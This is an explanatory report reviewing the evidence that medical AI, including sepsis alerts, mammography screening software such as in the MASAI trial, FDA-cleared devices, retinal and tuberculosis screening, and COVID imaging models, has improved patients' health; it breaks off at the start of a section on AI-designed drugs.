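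A London hospital network allowed a better comparison by switching on a digital sepsis alert in phases, so that researchers could compare patients whose alerts were visible to staff with those whose alerts ran silently. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports that when staff could see the alert, flagged patients had a 14% relative reduction in hospital deaths and were 35% more likely to receive intravenous antibiotics within an hour. Because the same rule flagged both groups, extra diagnoses could not have lowered the death rate. But the phases were not randomised, so other improvements at the hospitals during those months could have contributed to the fall.

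*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) avoids the dilution problem by counting deaths among all inpatients. The researchers trained a statistical model on 86,884 stays at one health system from before staff could see Epic's sepsis scores. The model predicted that 1.82% of patients in the next 14,254 stays would have died without the scores, but 1.21% died.

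That would mean a third fewer deaths from all causes, which is hard to believe of a sepsis alert. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, patients with sepsis accounted for 755 of 1,631 hospital deaths, or 46%. If the share was similar here and the alert helped only patients with sepsis, it would have had to prevent about 70% of their deaths. The system had also been live only from late August to late December, so the comparison included none of the late winter. A healthier mix of patients or an error in the prediction seems likely to explain much of the difference.

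### A general warning score

Epic also sells the Deterioration Index, which estimates the risk that a patient will worsen for any reason. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* covers a 2026 study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals. The share who died fell from 23.1% before the hospitals introduced the system to 18.6% afterwards. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk, so differences between the patients accounted for about a quarter of the apparent improvement.

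Besides changing their software, the hospitals trained staff and sent alerts straight to rapid response teams, the critical care staff who attend deteriorating patients. The share of high-risk patients those teams saw rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. One of the senior authors credited the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm". An Epic spokesperson had earlier told Becker's Hospital Review that the model helped save an estimated 100 lives there. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the model's effect from that of the extra visits.

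The hospitals also may not have needed machine learning. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six warning scores at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can calculate by adding points for vital signs, had an AUROC of 0.831, while the Deterioration Index had about 0.80. A hospital that sent rapid response teams to patients with high scores on the simpler system might have done just as well.

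*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* uses a stronger design to study the index in four units of one hospital. It compares patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be almost equally ill. Its main outcome was escalation of care, which includes emergency calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrest. Fewer escalations may mean patients stayed healthier, but the result does not show how many survived because of the alert.

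### What the randomised trials found

The largest randomised trial of a sepsis alert used no machine learning. SCREEN, run by Arabi and colleagues, randomised 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals and analysed 60,055 admissions, according to Critical Care Reviews. Its alert showed nurses and doctors a message when a patient had at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state within 12 hours.

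SCREEN had a stepped-wedge design. The alerts first ran silently on every ward, then groups of wards made them visible in a random order until all had done so. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so patients with visible alerts were, on average, treated later in the pandemic. At admission, 11.8% of them had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of patients with silent alerts.

Before adjustment, 937 of 29,442 patients with visible alerts (3.2%) died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) without visible alerts. After the researchers adjusted for the calendar period and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (plausible range 7% to 23%). The absolute reduction was about half a percentage point, or one fewer death for every 206 admissions.

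Adjustment can reveal a real benefit that the raw death rates hide. Suppose that, without visible alerts, 2.8% of patients die in the early part of a trial and 3.9% die in the later part, when the hospitals are treating sicker people. Suppose also that visible alerts cut both rates by 15%. If three quarters of the patients without visible alerts are treated early and three quarters of those with them are treated late, both groups have a raw death rate of about 3.1%. The adjusted figure is therefore the right one to use in a stepped-wedge trial, but the result depends on the statistical model having captured the effects of the pandemic correctly.

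Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* calls the benefit "minuscule" and objects that the trial counted only deaths in hospital. It puts the raw benefit at one life per 1,000 patients, but the raw death rate was slightly higher with visible alerts. Its objection to counting only hospital deaths is stronger, because a patient who went home and died the next week counted as a survivor. If the estimate of one life saved per 206 admissions is right, that would be a large benefit from a cheap rule.

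The estimated 15% fall in all deaths may be too high. By the same reasoning as for Epic's model, if the alert helped only patients with sepsis, it would have had to prevent about a third of their deaths, although a rule based on vital signs could also help patients deteriorating for other reasons. The changes in care were modest. Among patients who triggered the rule, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when they could not. Lactate testing rose from 10.3% to 14.2%.

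The alerts may also have done harm. After adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts had 20% higher odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment, 24% higher odds of an emergency call for a cardiac or respiratory arrest, and 30% higher odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often follows antibiotic use. But they were less likely to need drugs to raise their blood pressure, and less likely to acquire drug-resistant bacteria.

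Smaller trials have not settled the question. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomised trials with 3,409 patients, all published before SCREEN. The odds of death were 16% lower with an alert, but the plausible range ran from 40% lower to 18% higher, which is compatible with both SCREEN's result and no benefit. In the four trials that measured time to antibiotics, patients with an alert received them only five minutes sooner on average, which at 4% an hour would save almost no lives.

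Epic's model has had one small randomised trial. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomised 598 emergency patients in Cleveland to usual care or to care in which the model alerted doctors and pharmacists. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the usual-care group. The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a realistic difference in deaths.

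The best evidence that machine learning can prevent hospital deaths comes from a system that warns of deterioration in general, not sepsis specifically. It analyses notes and measurements as nurses enter them. A cluster-randomised trial tested it in 74 hospital units, covering about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital where staff had the system and 0.95% where they did not, a difference of one death for every 250 patients.

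The promise that automated sepsis alerts would save lives has been partly kept. SCREEN found that a simple rule had a benefit in one country, along with some probable harm, but this verdict would change if a second large trial did not find the benefit. Epic's model, TREWS and COMPOSER were meant to reduce sepsis deaths through machine learning, but no trial has been large enough to settle whether machine learning does so. A trial listed by Syfrah began recruiting in February 2026 and aims to enrol 150,000 patients, but its main outcome is how soon staff measure vital signs after a risk score rises.

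## Has AI made breast cancer screening better?

Screening mammography is an X-ray of the breasts that health services offer to women without symptoms, to find cancers while they are still small. It can fail by missing a cancer or by sending a healthy woman for further tests. Since the 1990s, companies have sold software intended to reduce the number of missed cancers, and the early products spread across the United States before anyone had established whether they helped.

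### The promise of 1998

The early software is known as computer-aided detection. A radiologist read the mammogram as usual, then switched on a program that marked suspicious areas for a second look. The US regulator FDA (1998) approved one such product, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, and reported that radiologists found about 80 of every 100 cancers without it and almost 88 with it, an increase of 10%. Three years later the company was advertising up to twice that gain. AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology hits million mark* (2001) gives the company's estimate that up to 20,500 more cancers could be detected early for every 100,000 that screening already found.

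Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payments for the software in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

The first large study of the software, published in 2007, covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which had introduced it. At those seven, radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before they had the software and 4.20 after. Biopsies rose by a fifth, and specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but with only 156 cancers in the later period, the rise could easily have been chance. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised in NEJM Clinician, found slightly lower specificity and no change in sensitivity.

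A 2015 comparison of 625,625 mammograms covered digital equipment and radiologists who had had years to get used to the software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 either way. By then the software was costing Americans more than $400 million a year, but it had not delivered the improvement promised in 1998. None of these studies was randomised, but an improvement of 10% or 20% should have been visible in so many mammograms.

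One likely reason is the number of false alarms, which was also a problem with sepsis alerts. The programs put up to four marks on an average mammogram, and radiologists had to dismiss nearly 2,000 false marks for every one that pointed to a cancer.

### How the MASAI trial used AI

Newer programs learn from large collections of mammograms with known diagnoses. They can rank whole examinations by risk as well as mark suspicious spots. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested one such program, Transpara. In Sweden, as in most European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram.

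*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that used AI software, Transpara, to decide how many radiologists read each examination. Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, on a scale calibrated so that roughly a tenth of examinations would receive each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to display these marks only after they had looked at the images without them.

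However, the radiologists could see the AI's risk score from the start. The researchers wanted them to look harder at high-risk scans and to be slower to recall women whose scans were low-risk. About 1% of scans, those with the highest risk, carried an extra flag with an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Radiologists recalled only 39% of the women with that flag, so they were clearly not just following the software. At least one radiologist still read every scan, despite forecasts that AI would replace them.

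Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The same sixteen radiologists read scans from both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read. A cancer charity and public bodies funded the trial.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
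| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (plausible range 9% to 51%). The AI group had 83 more recalls, made up of 76 more cancers and seven more false alarms. The benefit may have grown during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the increase in cancers found was about 20% among the first 80,033 women, which was not quite statistically significant. Hernström and colleagues suggest the radiologists learned to work with the software and came to trust it more, although chance could also explain the difference.

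### Did fewer cancers appear between screens?

Finding more cancers does not prove that women benefit, because some of those cancers would never have harmed them. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a screen that did not find them. For women who had reached their last scheduled screen, the researchers counted cancers diagnosed in the following two years. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. If a new method catches dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear between screens, although some grow so fast that no reader could have seen them at the previous screen.

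*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That is about one fewer interval cancer for every 4,800 women screened.

Dividing 1.55 by 1.76 gives 0.88, a 12% reduction, which became the headline figure. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) reported that AI had achieved this reduction, and ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* credits the company's own product, Transpara, with contributing to it.

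The trial did not prove that AI reduced interval cancers. It was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether AI-supported screening could be more than 20% worse than standard reading. The 95% confidence interval (the plausible range) for the ratio of interval cancer rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18. AI passed because 1.18 is below the limit of 1.20, but the range also includes 1, which would mean no difference. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* puts the absolute difference between 0.70 fewer and 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. If AI had no effect on interval cancers, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time.

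At the Swedish rates, researchers would need about 590,000 women in each group to reliably detect a 12% reduction, eleven times as many as in MASAI.

ScreenPoint also cites 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers (43 against 59), counting as aggressive every type except luminal A, which has the best outlook. Gommers and colleagues present this only as a descriptive comparison, one of several they made. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in nine.

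A July 2026 position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant but still describes AI-supported reading as part of the future of screening. These views are compatible because a programme short of radiologists might reasonably accept a method that cuts readings by nearly half if the result is probably no worse. Whether a possible 18% increase in interval cancers is tolerable is a matter of judgement.

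### Are the extra cancers ones that matter?

The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, was statistically significant, and it might seem to settle the matter. But the trial calculated sensitivity as

cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers),

which is 338 ÷ (338 + 82) with AI and 262 ÷ (262 + 93) without it. Finding more cancers at screening raises this figure even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. With 93 interval cancers instead of 82, sensitivity in the AI group would still have been 78.4%, so about two thirds of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening.

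Some of them may be overdiagnoses, cancers that would never have caused symptoms and whose treatment can only do harm. Counting both kinds, 420 women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosis, compared with 355 in the standard group. Two randomised groups of almost equal size should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with, so unless the difference is due to chance, the standard group should have about 65 cancers that nobody has found yet. The extra cases in the AI group were found early if those cancers turn up at the next screening round or later, and were overdiagnoses if they never do.

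The types of cancer are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Radiologists found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, with AI and six without it. The other 23 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue and might never do so, but the low-grade form, which is most likely to be harmless, did not increase. However, grade I invasive cancers, which usually grow slowly, rose from 67 to 100, accounting for more than half of the extra invasive cases.

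Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that her team plans to study the next screening round and the longer-term effect on advanced cancers (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*).

### Germany and other countries

Germany's PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), is the largest study of AI in routine screening. It compared 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read with AI and 201,079 whose scans were read without it. The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, tagged more than half of all scans as normal. Its "safety net" alerted radiologists when they were about to pass a scan it had rated highly suspicious. Those alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

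Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged scans with the AI viewer and switched to their old viewer for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. As a result, the AI group got more of the easy cases, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis. The raw detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it. After the researchers adjusted for the tag and the radiologists who read each scan, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, or 17.6% higher with AI.

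Adjusting in that direction makes sense, because the control group had more of the suspicious scans. But the adjustment more than doubles the estimated benefit, so PRAIM is much weaker evidence than MASAI despite having four times as many women. Vara employees also co-wrote the PRAIM paper.

PRAIM gives more cause for concern about overdiagnosis. Detection of in situ cancers of the milk ducts rose by 68%, while detection of invasive cancers rose by 8%, an increase that could be due to chance. In situ cancers made up about 60% of the extra cases, compared with 30% in MASAI. Eisemann and colleagues do not yet have figures for interval cancers, which could show whether finding the extra in situ cases prevented invasive ones.

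The German study also suggests that MASAI's 44% reduction in readings overstates the time saved. The second readings that MASAI dropped were of lower-risk scans, which probably take less time to read. German radiologists using AI spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on the others.

Other programmes have also found more cancers with AI. In a non-randomised comparison in Denmark, the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens with AI, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* covers ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, the AI-STREAM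 study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.01 without it. The review calculates an average across MASAI and these two studies but advises readers not to use it, because each study used AI differently.

That variety makes it hard to predict what another programme would gain. MASAI used one version of one program and one manufacturer's mammography machines, and all but two of its radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening. Less experienced readers might miss more when they read alone, or might accept too many of the software's marks. Swedish radiologists also recall about 2% of women, compared with about 9% in the 2015 American study. The trial has not yet shown whether the time saved is worth the price of the software, because its cost-effectiveness analysis is still under way.

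England has begun a larger trial, known as EDITH. The £10 million programme will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), and will run at 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported that recruitment had started by early December 2026.

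### Why AI did better this time

AI has improved breast cancer screening in some of the ways promised. In Sweden, it reduced radiologists' workload and found more cancers without significantly increasing false alarms. It may also reduce interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, but no trial has measured whether it reduces deaths.

That is still much more than computer-aided detection achieved, partly because the software is better. In PRAIM, the software tagged 57% of scans as normal, and these contained only 45 of the 2,881 cancers that radiologists found. (Radiologists may have missed others in these scans, since the tag could make them less careful.) A program that ranks scans this well can identify those that least need a second reading. ImageChecker only added marks for radiologists to check after they had finished their own reading.

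The gain in MASAI also depended on normally having two radiologists read each mammogram. American clinics usually have only one, so they could not save work in the same way. The Korean result is a better guide to what they might expect.

The new software was also tested more rigorously. The FDA approved ImageChecker based on its manufacturer's studies, and researchers did not publish a large study of computer-aided detection in ordinary practice until nine years later. MASAI randomised women within a working screening programme and followed them for interval cancers. Yet Eisemann and colleagues called for "urgent efforts" to bring AI into screening guidelines a year before MASAI reported its interval cancer results, and before they had reported their own.

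## Across medical AI as a whole, how often has a benefit to patients been shown?

Few medical AI products have had a trial like MASAI. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. It linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward in time. For three devices (0.2%), the trial's main measure was patients' health.

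### How the researchers counted, and what they could miss

The researchers combined the FDA's public list with a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology. They used a program to extract trial registration numbers from the FDA's device summaries, then checked the matches by hand. They also ran automated searches of PubMed, an index of medical papers, for each device's name along with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission".

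A trial counted as patient-centred if its main measure was death, serious illness, hospital admission, quality of life, symptoms or the ability to manage daily life. Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured accuracy or another substitute for health, and three measured a process such as workflow. The other three tested whether patients did better, but the paper does not report whether they did. Some of the 34 may not have been prospective, since the paper's own table classes four as retrospective.

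The method is also likely to miss trials. A manufacturer writes the FDA summary when it applies for clearance, so a trial that starts after the product goes on sale may not appear in it. A hospital may also register a trial without using the product's commercial name. Antonissen and colleagues surveyed radiology products in Europe by searching PubMed for product and company names, then checking company websites and a product register by hand. Of the 421 papers they added, 147 came from the manual search, so PubMed alone would have missed about a third.

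Evidence can also take years to appear. Antonissen and colleagues followed 85 products from 2020 to 2023. Over that period, the share without a peer-reviewed paper fell from 61% to 19%, and the share with evidence beyond technical performance and accuracy rose from 20% to 43%. About half of the 1,357 American devices reached the market in 2024 or 2025, so some may be too new to have a finished trial.

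Death or illness is the wrong measure for some devices. Much radiology software sharpens images or measures organs, and its maker may promise only a quicker scan. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* tested software that examines the eyes of people with diabetes without a doctor, and it provides good evidence of a productivity gain. Each specialist completed 1.59 patient visits an hour on days when the clinic used the software, compared with 1.14 on other days.

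Even if the researchers had missed nine out of every ten devices tested for their effect on patients' health, the true number would be only 30, or about 2% of the total.

### How often randomised trials succeed

Most published randomised trials of medical AI report success. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) found 86 trials published by November 2023, of which 70 (81%) met their main aim. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) judged 40 of 54 trials (74%) positive. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) counted 22 positive trials out of 31 (71%) for heart disease and stroke, and *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* counted 11 out of 19 (58%)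 for primary care.

The trials that Han and colleagues reviewed had these main aims:

| Main aim | Trials | Met the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic yield or performance | 46 | 35 |
| Care management | 18 | 17 |
| Patient behaviour and symptoms | 15 | 12 |
| Clinicians' decisions | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 86 | 70 |

The review does not separately count the trials that measured patient outcomes. The trials of behaviour and symptoms come closest to such a group, although one measured whether patients followed up a referral. Some care management trials measured outcomes, such as how often radiotherapy patients needed acute care, but others measured how long patients' blood sugar stayed within a target range. Even if every trial in both groups counted, only 38% of the trials would have patient outcomes as their main aim.

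Gastroenterology accounted for 37 of the 86 trials, and four research groups or companies ran 24 of those. Most tested software that marks abnormalities on live video of the gut. Han and colleagues cite a review of 21 colonoscopy trials in which AI helped doctors find more polyps but did not significantly increase detection of advanced adenomas, the growths that matter most for preventing cancer. A trial can therefore meet its main aim even if the extra polyps found would never have done harm.

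AI also saved time less often than its promoters suggest. Of the 52 trials that measured time, 18 found that work took significantly less time with AI, 13 found that it took more, and 21 found no significant difference. All five of the radiology trials found a saving, but only two of the 32 gastroenterology trials did, and 12 of the 32 found that procedures took longer.

The success rates in these reviews are probably higher than the rate across the whole field. Pearce, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2023), in *The role of patient reported outcome measures in trials*, identified 627 registered trials of AI health technologies, but Han and colleagues note that only nine were easy to identify as published. Many others may have been unfinished, and nobody knows how many had disappointing results. Showing a benefit was also easier in 12 of the 54 trials that Ceccarelli and colleagues reviewed, because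 the control group was on a waiting list or received nothing.

### Trials that measured patients' health

Only three of the 31 heart and stroke trials had death, a new vascular event or the return of a disease as their main measure, and all three showed a benefit on that measure. A trial in Taiwan tested software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, with 15,965 hospital patients. The death rate over 90 days was 17% lower when doctors had the software's help (plausible range 1% to 30%). In a Chinese trial with 21,603 stroke patients, those at hospitals with an AI decision support system had a 26% lower rate of new strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths over three months (plausible range 7% to 42%). In the third trial, an irregular heartbeat returned less often when AI guided the procedure to treat it.

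These are some of the best results in medical AI, but a tally of successes is a poor summary of them because it gives every trial the same weight. A British trial of AI stethoscopes covered 1,553,175 patients, 92% of the patients in the review by Ong and colleagues, and did not find a significant change in new diagnoses of heart failure. In a tally, it is one failure, with the same weight as the one success from a 27-patient trial of medication monitoring.

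In *Benefits and harms associated with the use of AI-related algorithmic decision-making systems*, Wilhelm, Steckelberg and Rebitschek (2024) considered only studies that were registered in advance and measured patients' health. Of the 19 they found, 12 (63%) reported at least one benefit. Only eight documented adverse events, so there is less evidence on harm.

According to the review, deaths fell in two of the five studies that measured them, but both falls are suspiciously large. In one trial of 243 stroke patients, mortality fell from 31% to 13% after hospitals introduced software that detects blocked brain arteries. But Ong and colleagues report that the software brought treatment forward by only about 11 minutes, which could hardly have more than halved mortality. The other study reported that a sepsis alert reduced hospital deaths from 21.3% to 9.0%, a far bigger effect than the 15%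 reduction in SCREEN, the much larger Saudi trial.

Only five of the 19 studies tested an externally validated model and avoided a high risk of bias. Two of the five found a benefit. In one, software helped decide whether patients should start with low- or high-intensity therapy for depression. Among patients with less complex problems, 52.3% had a good result with the software and 45.1% without it. In the other, fewer cancer patients received systemic drug treatment at the end of life.

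### Primary care

General practices and community clinics usually have fewer specialists to consult than hospitals do, so an AI adviser might help them more. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, searched for studies from 2011 to 2025 in which clinicians used AI while caring for real patients. They found ten, including six randomised trials. Two of the trials measured outcomes that matter to patients, and neither showed a benefit.

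The first was a trial of 184 children with asthma. Attacks occurred in 12% of those whose clinicians had AI support and 15% of the others. The trial was so small that the result is compatible with anything from 63% lower to 96% higher odds of an attack, so it hardly tests the promise.

The second trial, with 724 adults, gives more reason for doubt. An AI tool gave physiotherapists treating muscle and joint pain suggestions based on similar past patients. After 12 weeks, 55.4% of patients in the AI group and 54.8% in the control group reported a good overall effect. Fewer patients in the AI group had a clinically important improvement in everyday function (59.7%, compared with 70.3%). The physiotherapists used the tool mainly to reinforce what they already did, so the trial provides little evidence about what would happen if they followed its advice.

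AI did better at finding disease, though not consistently. In a trial of 22,641 patients, software that reads ECGs raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1%. In another trial, software searched medical records for signs of dementia, and doctors made no more new diagnoses than usual (10.3% with the software, 12.4% without it). When clinics combined the software with a questionnaire for patients, the figure was 15.4%. No group had the questionnaire alone, so the software may not have contributed to the increase.

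Jain and colleagues rated the evidence on patient outcomes as low-certainty and concluded that AI may make little or no difference in the two settings studied. A second review, *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, found 11 studies, five of which reported effects on patients. The Kenyan trial of an LLM assistant, which was published too late to be included in the first review, did not show a benefit to patients either.

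### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and this damage can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. When Google began working with clinics in Thailand, the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retina specialists. Nurses already photographed patients' eyes, but patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to assess the photographs. Google's software was meant to assess them within minutes.

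It had done very well in laboratory tests. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, reported an AUROC of 0.99 on two sets of photographs. In a later test on images from Thailand's national screening programme, its sensitivity was 97%, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders, but the test included only photographs clear enough to grade.

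Clinics could not choose their photographs in this way. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed nurses using the software at 11 Thai clinics in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade, often because nurses had taken them in rooms that were not dark enough. Patients with rejected images were supposed to see a specialist elsewhere, even if a nurse could see the eye looked healthy. Uploading an image could take 60 to 90 seconds, and at one clinic the internet failed for two hours, halving the number of patients the nurses could screen that day.

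Despite these problems, the software detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022), a study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. Specialists who reviewed the same images detected 84.8%. Specificity was about 95% for both. The programme referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist, including those with unreadable images or poor eyesight.

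Han and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Rwanda in which patients who received an AI result immediately were more likely to attend their referral than those who waited for a clinician's reading. Google said in October 2024 that its software had supported 600,000 screenings worldwide, and that partners in India and Thailand planned six million more over ten years. Many patients have received the fast, accurate screening that was promised, but the Thai study had no comparison group without AI and did not measure whether fewer people lost their sight.

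Unreadable photographs have also been a problem outside Thailand and for systems other than Google's. In an Australian study of glaucoma screening in general practice, which Jain and colleagues reviewed, the AI could analyse images from only 277 of 414 participants.

### COVID-19 scans and X-rays

In early 2020, laboratory tests for COVID-19 were scarce and slow, and researchers hoped that AI could diagnose the disease from chest images instead. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed the resulting papers from January to October 2020. Their search returned 2,212 studies, of which 415 were relevant. Only 62 of those passed a basic check of quality and reporting, and the reviewers judged none of the models in them fit for clinical use.

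Many of the flaws were in the data. Researchers used public image collections that others had assembled from earlier ones, so the same patient's image could appear in both the training set and the test set. Some used X-rays of children aged one to five as examples of people without COVID-19, while their COVID-19 patients were adults. A model could then score well by distinguishing children from adults.

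DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed that models trained to detect COVID-19 from X-rays learned shortcuts. The models relied partly on text markers at the edges of the X-rays and on patients' positioning, which differed between the hospitals that supplied the images. They looked accurate on images from familiar sources but did much worse on those from new hospitals.

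The promised diagnostic tool was not available in usable form during the months when it would have mattered most. But the reviewers' verdict on how researchers built and tested the models does not prove that a sound model was impossible.

### Tuberculosis X-rays

Software for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays has a better record, partly because its task is more modest. It gives each X-ray a score, and people with high scores then have a laboratory test for diagnosis. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) conditionally recommended that programmes could use such software as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over, but it rated the supporting evidence as low in certainty.

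In *Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting*, Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) tested five AI products on X-rays of 23,954 people in Bangladesh. All five did better than the three local radiologists who read the same images. Each could have halved the number of laboratory tests while still catching more than 90% of cases. A programme that cannot afford to test everyone could use that saving to screen many more people.

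MacPherson, Webb and colleagues (2021) randomised 1,462 clinic patients in Malawi to one of three kinds of care and measured whether they received treatment (*Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough in Malawi*).

| | Patients | Started tuberculosis treatment within 56 days | Median wait for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 473 | 5 (1.1%) | 11 days |
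| HIV screening | 492 | 8 (1.6%) | 6 days |
| HIV screening and X-ray with software | 497 | 15 (3.0%) | 1 day |

The second and third groups are the fairest comparison because they differ only in the X-ray screening. Seven more people started treatment in the group with screening, but with numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial also could not separate the effect of the software from that of the X-ray itself, because neither of the other groups had X-ray screening with a human reader. There is strong evidence that software can read these X-rays as well as people can. The evidence that it gets more people treated is promising but limited, and the trial was far too small to show whether it prevents deaths.

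### What to expect of a typical promise

If a device on the FDA's list promises better health, that promise has most likely never been tested. *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) points out that the count of 1,357 devices does not show that the untested ones are unsafe or ineffective. Of the 86 trials that Han and colleagues reviewed, only one found that AI did significantly worse on the main measure.

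No one can assume that 70% or 80% of the untested devices would succeed in a trial, because companies and researchers choose which products to test and which measures to use, and most of the successes concern accuracy or the process of care. A buyer who knows only that a product has FDA clearance therefore has little basis for estimating its effect on patients' health.

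## Have drugs designed with AI reached patients?

Promises about drugs are easier to check than promises about devices, because a drug company normally has to show in human trials that a new drug works, while a device maker can often sell its product without a trial of its effect on patients' health. As of October 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest candidate, a psoriasis pill called zasocitinib, is under review, with a decision due in early 2027, though its discoverer doubts that it should count as a drug discovered or designed by AI.

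### What was promised

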